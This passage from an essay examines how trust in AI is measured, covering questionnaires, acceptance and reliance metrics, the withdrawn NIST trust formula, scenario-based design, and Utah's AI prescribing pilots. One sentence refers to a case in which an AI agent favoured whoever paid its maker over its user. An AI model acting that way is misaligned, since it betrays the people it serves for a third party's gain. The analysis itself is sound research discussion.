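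In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers reporting experiments on people's trust in AI, selected from 5,026 search results. They took trust to have three elements (vulnerability, positive expectations and an attitude) and found that the experiments did not fully incorporate them. Some studies may therefore have measured something other than trust. According to the *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, nine papers used the definition from John Lee's work on automation and only five used the 1995 definition.

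Vereschak and colleagues offer 16 guidelines and illustrate them with an example in which designers want to evaluate trust in an AI system for university admissions. According to the guidelines, participants need something at stake. An admissions officer who sorts invented applicants for a flat fee loses nothing if she turns away a brilliant one. The designers should also remember that a committee may make the real decision, and that the system affects students who don't use it.

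The survey covers only experiments in which a person made the final decision, so it can't show how well researchers measure trust in agents that send emails or book rooms themselves. Users have fewer chances to catch these agents' mistakes.

### Counting use as trust

A company can record what people do instead of asking them questions. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, said in 2023 that Copilot was behind an average of 46 per cent of developers' code. Baltes and colleagues note that the makers of such tools can record in detail which suggestions developers accept, reject or change. Some of the papers that Baltes and colleagues criticise for treating acceptance as trust have authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have a commercial interest in more people using the tools.

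Developers also accept suggestions for reasons other than trust, such as a deadline or an automatic test that will soon catch any error. Baltes and colleagues add that even if acceptance did measure trust, it would not show whether the trust was appropriate. For example, if a team accepts more insecure code after an update, its acceptance rate rises but its product becomes less secure.

Acceptance rates also combine different risks. Suppose a developer accepts 90 of 100 suggestions about page layout and 2 of 10 about processing payments. Her overall rate is 84 per cent, which looks like strong trust, but she rejects most suggestions where a mistake could cost customers money. If she did only layout work the next month, her rate would rise to 90 per cent without any change in her attitude.

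Baltes and colleagues conclude that software developers can't aim to increase trust without knowing what trust involves, because they would have nothing to compare the result with. They write that trust becomes "an empty marketing concept" without a tested model of it.

### What a questionnaire score hides

Most researchers who study trust in AI use questionnaires. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested the most popular one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for research on automation. This questionnaire has seven positive statements, such as "I am confident in the system", and five negative ones. Many researchers reverse the scores for the negative statements and average all twelve into a single trust score.

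In the test, 1,485 people in the United States each watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the questionnaire after each. One of the two systems behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The bad car did not appear to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

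Scharowski and colleagues found that a single score fitted the answers poorly and that separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better. One measure of misfit fell from 0.157 to 0.103, still above the 0.06 they wanted it to be below. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, weaker than the correlation of about −0.95 that Jian and colleagues had found. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply respond differently to negative wording, which could produce two scores even if trust and distrust were a single attitude.

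Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a chatbot to write poems, which it does well, but double-checks every scientific reference it provides. Suppose she gives all the positive statements 6 out of 7 because of the poems, and all the negative ones 6 because of the references. Her single score is 4.3, almost the same as the 4 of a newcomer who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout. Separate scores for the positive and negative statements distinguish the two users, but still don't show which task she trusts the chatbot with. A researcher could find that out by asking her about poems and references separately.

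The results also cast doubt on whether the questionnaire measures willingness to accept risk. Participants rated the risk in the bad chatbot's video at 46 out of 100 and in the bad car's at 89, but their average trust scores were almost identical, at 2.00 and 2.06 out of 7. Such low scores leave little room for a difference. Across all four videos, though, how well the system behaved accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in trust, while the type of system, car or chatbot, accounted for less than 1 per cent. Participants seem to have judged the systems' performance more than what they would risk on them. They were also watching the videos safely at home, and the chatbot's task, comparing a mouse with an elephant, was one hardly anyone needs help with.

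### Agreeing with the AI

Other researchers ask people to make a decision, show them an AI's advice, and let them change their minds. The simplest measures count how often people end up agreeing with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of 22 experiments, points out that neither count shows whether people were right to agree.

Suppose two loan officers, Ruth and Helen, each decide on 100 applications before seeing an AI's recommendations. Each initially disagrees with the AI about 20 of them. The AI is right about 10 of these, and the officer is right about the other 10.

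| | Ruth | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Agreed with the AI in the end | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Switched when the AI was right | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Kept her own answer when the AI was wrong | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The simple counts are identical, although Ruth used the AI perfectly and Helen would have done better to ignore it. The last two rows, which researchers call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, show the difference. Ten of the 22 experiments used the first. The review included only experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some way, so it leaves out research that counts only agreement or switching.

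Even the better measures describe what people do rather than how willing they are to accept risk, and people's reliance on an AI often differs from the trust they report. Helen might distrust the AI but follow it because her manager questions every disagreement. The measures also work only when there is a right answer to compare with. A loan applicant eventually repays or defaults, but there is no right answer for a condolence letter drafted by a chatbot.

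The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or paid online workers, and that many gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. About a third used a simulated AI. Stakes also affect the results, because people are less likely to follow an AI blindly when a mistake would matter to them. The review contrasts sending an unprofessional email to one's boss with judging the mood of a tweet. A company that tested its assistant on tweets would learn little about whether people would trust it to email their bosses.

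### A formula for trust

In 2021 two researchers proposed a way to build the user and the task into a calculation. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards. They represented trust as T(u, s, a), the trust of user u in system s in context a. In simplified form, their formula is

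T = user's general tendency to trust AI × user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness.

The last term of the formula combines nine characteristics, including accuracy, safety and privacy. The user decides how much each one matters compared with the others. The formula multiplies this weight by the system's score on the characteristic and divides the result by the risk of the situation, rated from 1 to 10. Stanton and Jensen apply the formula to a doctor who uses a diagnostic system in a critical care unit and a student who uses a system that picks music.

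| | Doctor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| System's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Risk | 10 | 2 |
| Weight the user gives to accuracy | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy's contribution to perceived trustworthiness | 0.012 | 0.092 |

The draft gives the doctor's weight as 12 per cent, but her ratings work out at 9/65, or 13.8 per cent. The same accuracy contributes about seven times as much to the student's trust as to the doctor's. The reason is clear from the agency's announcement of the draft (NIST, 2021): a listener can skip a bad song, while a wrong cancer diagnosis is far more serious.

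The contrast between the two scenarios is more convincing than the formula. The formula divides by risk, which is 10 for the diagnostic system, and its weights add up to 1, so even a perfect diagnostic system would get only 0.1 for technical trustworthiness. The student's music system gets 0.29, even though it scores zero for privacy, accountability and objectivity. Stanton and Jensen interpret T as the likelihood that the user will trust the system, so the doctor would have at most a one in ten chance of trusting a flawless one. They call the formula illustrative and say the relationships between its parts need research, but dividing by risk in this way can't be right.

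The formula also leaves out what the user stands to gain, what she could do instead, and the patient, who has the most to lose. A scenario would have to include all three. The formula would give the same result for a doctor with a specialist down the corridor and a doctor alone on a night shift.

Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, attacked the draft in *Standard Evasions*, published in Real Life. Keyes argues that it treats mistrust as a matter of users' perceptions, so the remedy is to change what users think, and the system needs to change only as far as that helps to change their minds. The draft also imagines only one person and one system, but a voice assistant such as Alexa also serves the company that made it. Keyes and two colleagues had interviewed trans people about voice assistants. The interviewees expected the assistants to work, but worried about what Apple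 and Amazon wanted from them. Keyes calls such systems "untrustworthy because they work". People who have no choice about using a system may simply be "trapped".

Keyes is partly unfair to Stanton and Jensen, who distinguish trust from trustworthiness and present their draft as a complement to NIST's separate work on trustworthy systems. But the formula supports the complaint. In the doctor's case, raising the system's accuracy from 90 to 100 per cent would increase T by about 2 per cent, while raising the user experience score from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase it by 12.5 per cent. A company could therefore raise T more by improving the screen design than by improving the diagnoses.

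Higher trust may not help the user either. A VentureBeat (2021) article on the draft described an experiment at IBM in which people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Showing them how confident the AI was in each prediction increased their trust but did not improve their decisions.

NIST invited comments on the draft until 30 July 2021, and Stanton asked for suggestions for testing the ideas experimentally. The agency withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023. It gave no reason in its notice, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the critics persuaded anyone.

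### Trust in AI at large

Some philosophers would object that not all trust is about a particular matter. If trust is like love, as Domenicucci and Holton suggest, "I trust my assistant" could be a complete statement, and asking "to do what?" would misunderstand it.

But love is for a particular person. A long-term user might feel something similar towards one assistant, but "AI" includes chatbots, self-driving cars and credit scores made by different companies, so there is no single party to trust. Jacovi and colleagues take the opposite view of general trust, arguing that broad trust in an AI is built on many contracts, or specific things people trust it to do, each of which needs its own evaluation. On that view, the user's general trust comes from many particular experiences, and checking whether it is well placed requires looking at those experiences.

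Even if general trust is basic, a company that claims to have increased it needs to show that people became more willing to accept some risk from the assistant. To do that, it would have to specify the users, their tasks and what they could lose. Domenicucci and Holton could answer that a general attitude is more than the sum of such cases. That may be true, but it doesn't give the company another way to detect a change.

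Mayer and colleagues include a different kind of general trust in their account, a person's propensity to trust others. Julian Rotter's questionnaire, which they discuss, measures it with statements such as "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises". They cite evidence that people's scores are related to their behavior in a simulated agency. A similar questionnaire about AI could help predict who will try a new assistant before knowing anything about it. But propensity is a fairly stable trait of the person, so it would be strange for a company to claim credit for it.

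Population surveys raise a similar problem because they often ask how far people trust AI in general. Suppose a survey of 10,000 adults finds that 40 per cent trust AI, down from 45 per cent two years earlier. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the fall is probably real. If the wording stayed the same, a government could reasonably conclude that the public has become warier of the word "AI", and could compare age groups or regions.

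A fall in the share of people who say they trust AI doesn't show that they have become less willing to use any particular system. Suppose that 60 per cent of people trust AI translation and 20 per cent trust facial recognition by the police, and that everyone who answers a survey question about trust in AI has one or the other in mind. If five-eighths of them think of translation, 45 per cent will say they trust AI. If only half think of translation after two years of news stories about wrongful arrests, the figure will fall to 40 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind about either system.

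The survey could avoid this by asking about translation and facial recognition separately. People's answers do vary with the use, as when the Italian participants rated AI higher for insurance than for personal relationships. Even then, a commuter whom the police might mistake for a suspect would understand "Do you trust facial recognition?" differently from a shopkeeper who hopes the police will catch a thief.

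## How is a user scenario about trust written and tested?

Software designers write a short story in which a particular person uses a system for some purpose, then discuss the story instead of the system in general. This helps people notice when they have different incidents in mind, as a commuter and a shopkeeper might when arguing about facial recognition.

In *Five reasons for scenario-based design*, the computer scientist John Carroll argues that scenarios help developers reflect on a design while they are still working on it. A scenario is concrete but easy to change, which suits a project whose details are still uncertain. In his book *Making Use*, Carroll contrasts this approach with textbook methods that manage complexity through abstraction. He calls a scenario "a concrete story about use" and gives a short example in which someone turns on a computer, sees a button labelled Start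 and presses it with the mouse. He and Mary Beth Rosson described a fuller scenario as having a setting, people with goals, and a sequence of actions and events. They also wanted designers to list the good and bad effects that each feature might have on the people in the story.

Designers also use personas, which are profiles of typical users, and lists of requirements. For the consultant's email assistant, a persona might be "Maya, 42, runs a small consultancy and hates paperwork", and a requirement might be "the assistant shall show which message each date came from". Unlike either of these, a scenario describes an occasion on which Maya could lose something. At ten to five, a client asks when the report will be ready. Maya's train leaves at five, and she has to decide whether to open the draft. Designers can now see that showing the source of the date doesn't help her unless she has time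 to look at it.

In 2019 Christine Wolf proposed using scenarios to design explanations of AI. She used them to work out what explanations people would need from software that monitors older people at home, once it was in use. For example, a daughter who gets an alert at work needs to know whether to leave at once, while a nurse may want to know which sensor triggered it.

### What a trust scenario has to contain

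Carroll's story about a person with the Start button works as a scenario, but not as one about trust, because the person has nothing to lose. The 1995 definition of trust supplies most of what it lacks.

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, so a scenario about it needs a user who could lose something, a trustee, which may be the AI, its maker or both, and a task she expects the trustee to do. The scenario should describe what she could lose rather than what the average customer could. It should also include her own estimate of how likely the loss is, even if it is far from the true figure, because she has to recognise the risk.

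The writer has to list the user's alternatives, including doing nothing, because someone with no choice may cooperate without trusting. The user's potential gain doesn't need a separate entry because, as in Coleman's rule, it is the difference between the task going well and her best alternative. Her willingness must not depend on monitoring, so the scenario needs to state what she can check. A reader can then ask whether she would still go ahead if she couldn't check it. The scenario also has to identify the trusting action, the moment at which she is exposed to the risk.

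Defining trust as willingness to accept risk doesn't settle whether accepting it is wise, so the scenario also needs evidence that would show the trust is warranted. It should also include the remedy if things go wrong, because that changes how much the user could lose. A full refund the next morning removes most of the user's vulnerability, much more than damages after three years in court.

### An AI that prescribes acne cream

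The Utah Department of Commerce's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* page gives the office's mission as "strengthening trust in AI activities in Utah". That is too general to fill in any of these entries, but one of the office's pilots is specific enough to fill in all of them.

The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lasts a year. It lets an app from Nolla Health issue initial acne prescriptions to adults in Utah. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the starting price as $4.99 a month. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients prove their identity, consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes.

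According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app can prescribe only low-risk treatments for the skin's surface, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

Supervision loosens as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before it goes out. The app then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, physicians review a sample of at least 10 per cent of cases each month, plus any case with a side effect. The state and the company both describe the sample as monthly, though ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes it as weekly. To loosen supervision,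 the company needs 95 per cent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

The two people in the following scenarios are invented. Both scenarios take place while the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case within a week.

Dana is 24, works in a supermarket and lives two hours' drive from the nearest dermatologist. She has had spots around her mouth since the spring, and two creams from work haven't helped. On Tuesday night she pays the $4.99 fee, answers the app's questions and scans her face, and the app prescribes tretinoin. She can't tell whether the spots are acne or another rash that tretinoin would make worse. She could message a physician through the app for free, but the prescription looks official and she would feel silly asking. On Wednesday she collects the cream and puts it on. By Friday her skin is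 red and sore. This is only weak evidence that the cream is wrong for her, because tretinoin often irritates the skin at first even when it is the right treatment.

Dr Lowe oversees the app, and its prescriptions go out under his licence. On Friday afternoon he has 80 of that week's cases to review before he can go home. He has agreed with the AI about the last 60. The spots in Dana's photographs cluster around her mouth, and he would usually ask about that. He can message her, stop the treatment or mark the case as correct.

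| | Dana | Dr Lowe |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | The app, its maker and the physicians behind it | The app, its maker and the patients who fill in the questionnaire |
| Entrusted task | Recognise her condition and choose a safe treatment | Prescribe what he would have prescribed, and refer the rest |
| Possible loss | Sore skin, wasted weeks, a condition nobody has diagnosed | A malpractice claim, a complaint against his licence |
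| Own estimate of the risk | Low, because the state allowed the app | Low, because he agreed with the last 60 cases |
| Alternatives | Message a physician, drive to a dermatologist, live with the spots | Question the patient, stop the treatment, give up the job |
| Ability to check | She can feel the cream sting but can't judge the diagnosis | He can judge the photographs, but only after she has the cream |
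| Trusting action | Using the cream before a physician has seen her case | Letting prescriptions go out under his licence before he has read them |
| Evidence of warranted trust | The app seldom mistakes other rashes for acne, and she would hear if that changed | He would start to object if the AI got worse |
| Remedy | A free consultation, and the right to sue | Insurance that covers the AI's mistakes |

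Dana's trusting action is using the cream. She risks only $4.99 when she signs up, and she can still ask a physician about the prescription when she collects it. If the company counted downloads or subscriptions as trust, it would include people who never opened the tube. It would also miss how much Dana's exposure depends on when she joins. If she had been among the first 100 patients, two physicians would already have looked at her photographs, so using the cream would mostly have meant trusting them.

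Dana has a poor reason for thinking the risk is low. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI. Dana may also assume that the federal drug regulator has tested the app, but the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the questions of whether it is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed and received federal review. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations. This doesn't help Dana much, because the figure doesn't distinguish a disagreement about the strength of a cream from one about a missed disease, and clinicians who agree with the AI can also be wrong.

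The contract does give her some protection. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and it must label advertisements and disclose any deal to recommend a product. The disclosure rule covers the wedding hotel case, where an agent favoured whoever paid its maker.

Dr Lowe depends on Dana as well as on the AI. If she is pregnant and doesn't know it, she will answer the questionnaire wrongly, and better image recognition won't catch the mistake. He also has less choice than the table suggests, because the company and the state decide when reviews become less frequent, which exposes him to more risk.

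His position gets worse once he sees only a tenth of the cases. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and three are dangerously wrong. A random sample of 100 will miss all three about 73 per cent of the time. When it does, he has to hope that the patients report their side effects, and a patient like Dana may think hers are normal.

### Invented users and missing failures

Writers can make a scenario turn out almost any way they like. If Dana had ordinary acne and messaged a physician whenever she felt unsure, neither she nor the company would have anything to worry about. Designers who invent users without studying real ones tend to create people like this, who read every notice and tell the truth about their medical history. If the team then treats such a scenario as evidence about patients, it is worse than having no scenario.

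In *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues reviewed research on trust in AI for weather forecasting and other environmental sciences, and concluded that developers may underestimate how important it is to involve users. For the acne app, that would mean interviewing people with acne, including some who signed up and left. The company might learn that some patients don't realise the consultation is free, or that some share an account with a younger sister. Physicians might describe the Friday pile of cases, which a designer wouldn't think of after reading only the review procedure.

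Designers also leave out failures, because it is easiest to write a story in which the product works. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it starts from what could go wrong instead of what the product promises, which is a good rule for scenarios too. Dana's story needs versions in which the diagnosis is wrong, in which it is right but she is pregnant, and in which the app refers her to a physician unnecessarily. A patient who gets several unnecessary referrals may stop taking the necessary ones seriously.

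### Rewriting a vague proposal

Suppose the company next proposes that "explanations will make clinicians trust the system". Dr Lowe's scenario already supplies most of the details this proposal lacks. The clinicians are physicians who review the app's prescriptions, and the trusting action is to let a prescription go out on the AI's recommendation. The company must also describe the explanation, which might be the patient's photograph with a circle around each spot the AI counted, along with the rule the AI used to choose the treatment.

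The company could then predict that physicians who see these explanations will sign more of the AI's correct prescriptions without opening the patient's file, but will not sign more of its wrong ones.

To test this, researchers could give 60 physicians 100 old cases each, where the right treatment is known and the AI got 90 right and 10 wrong. Half the physicians see the explanations. Opening a file takes four minutes, and a physician loses part of her fee for each wrong prescription she signs. Suppose the averages come out like this.

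| Signed without opening the file | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prescriptions | 45 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| Wrong prescriptions | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Physicians with explanations signed 70 prescriptions without opening them, compared with 48 for physicians without explanations, so the company would have announced a success under the original wording. But the physicians with explanations signed 70 per cent of both the wrong and the correct prescriptions unopened. The explanations made them less careful and no better at choosing when to be careful, which refutes the new prediction. That prediction would also fail if physicians with explanations signed no more correct prescriptions than the others.

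Even if the result is good, the circles may have reassured physicians whether or not the circled spots had anything to do with the AI's choice. The researchers could check by giving a third group of physicians circles drawn around random spots. If that group signs just as many prescriptions unopened, the content of the explanations did not persuade the physicians.

A good explanation might also just make the AI's work quicker to check, which would be useful but isn't an increase in trust. The company could test this by removing the explanations after a month. If physicians immediately went back to opening every file, the explanations had saved them time without making them more willing to be vulnerable to the AI.

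### Described scenarios

Asking people to rate a written scenario is much cheaper than recruiting 60 physicians. Maryam Ashoori and Justin Weisz (2019), in a paper also called *In AI We Trust?*, used this method to study seven features of decisions made with AI, including what was at stake, whether a person or the AI made the final decision, and whether anyone could understand how the model worked. Each feature had two versions, which gives 128 combinations, and they assembled a scenario for each from ready-made sentences.

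The study recruited 362 people online and dropped 42 who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 320 rated one scenario about a prison sentence and one about a meal plan. Trustworthiness averaged 2.4 out of 4 for the meal plans and 2.0 for the prison sentences. Scenarios that promised information about how the model had been trained and tested averaged 2.4, against 2.0 for those that didn't. Models that people could understand averaged 2.4, against 2.1 for those they couldn't. Whether a person or the AI had the final say made no significant difference to the trustworthiness rating.

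Written scenarios let Ashoori and Weisz test 128 combinations of features, which would have been impractical with real systems. Because the combinations were random, the researchers could also separate the effect of one feature from the others. Each scenario got only five ratings, too few to learn much about any one combination, but every comparison between two versions of a feature used all 640 ratings.

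However, participants rated a process that would never be used on them. The scenarios didn't assign them a role, so some thought about the judge's position and others imagined themselves as the convicted person. Participants read that information about the training data would be available, but they never saw any, and real information might have alarmed them. Sentencing also differs from meal planning in more than the size of the loss, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of stakes. For example, participants worried that AI lacks empathy when it sentences someone, but nobody raised this about meals. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the loss, for instance by giving Dana a job interview on Friday in one version and a quiet week in the other.

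The method suits an early stage of design, when a company has ten ideas and can afford to build only two. It would measure trust more directly if researchers asked people with acne whether they would use the cream without waiting for a physician to see their photographs.

### Tasks with something to lose

People's answers to that question may not match what they do with a tube of cream in front of them. The physicians' experiment records actions, and since the researchers know which prescriptions are wrong, they can also check whether trust is well placed. But the physicians risk only a smaller fee, rather than a lawsuit and a harmed patient. They may also be more careful than usual because they know they are in a study.

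Patients are harder to test in this way, because no ethics committee would let researchers hand out wrong prescriptions to see who uses them. Researchers could instead offer patients a real choice between getting the prescription at once and waiting a day for a physician to check it. A physician would secretly check every prescription before it went out. Patients who chose not to wait would believe they were taking the risk, so the researchers would observe a trusting action without putting anyone in danger. But they would have to deceive the patients, and the test would stop working once patients heard about the secret check.

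### Staged deployment

In a pilot like Utah's, patients and physicians face real losses, at home and at work. Utah already has results from an earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of its renewal decisions, and with 97 per cent after a second physician had reviewed them. Physicians considered 69 per cent of the referrals appropriate.

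The measure depends partly on who does the judging, as the six-point gap between 91 and 97 shows. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also points out that the judges were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. But the state has begun an independent review. In both pilots, physicians review a recommendation the AI has already made, and some may go along with it. The state could test for this by asking a few physicians to choose a treatment from the photographs before they see the AI's choice.

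Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) described each agreement as a "controlled test" of one way of delivering a service. The state controls who takes part and what the AI may do. But the stages of the acne pilot don't include a comparison group of similar patients treated by physicians without the AI, so if Dana's skin clears up, nobody will know whether a physician would have cleared it sooner.

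The state has since tightened one of Doctronic's conditions in a way that fits the idea that trust is specific to a task. Originally, the AI could start renewing prescriptions without prior review after 250 prescriptions of any kind. Now it needs 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another.

Small samples limit what any early stage can show. Suppose physicians would agree with the acne app only 92 per cent of the time in the long run. If the state applied its 95 per cent target to 100 prescriptions, the app would still have about an 18 per cent chance of passing. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 200 has about a one in twelve chance of not appearing among 500 patients. This is a reason to keep collecting reports after supervision loosens, as the state requires. After a severe adverse event, the app has to go back to full review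 by physicians.

None of these figures measures whether patients trust the app. The company sends the state its agreement rates, referrals and complaints, but these don't distinguish a patient who accepted the risk of using the cream without asking anyone from one who never noticed it. All patients give informed consent, though many people agree to such forms without reading them. The company could plainly tell half of its new patients, just before they collect the cream, that no physician has looked at their case yet. If many more patients in that half then asked for a physician, a good part of those who didn't ask in the other half would have been unaware of the risk rather than willing to accept it.
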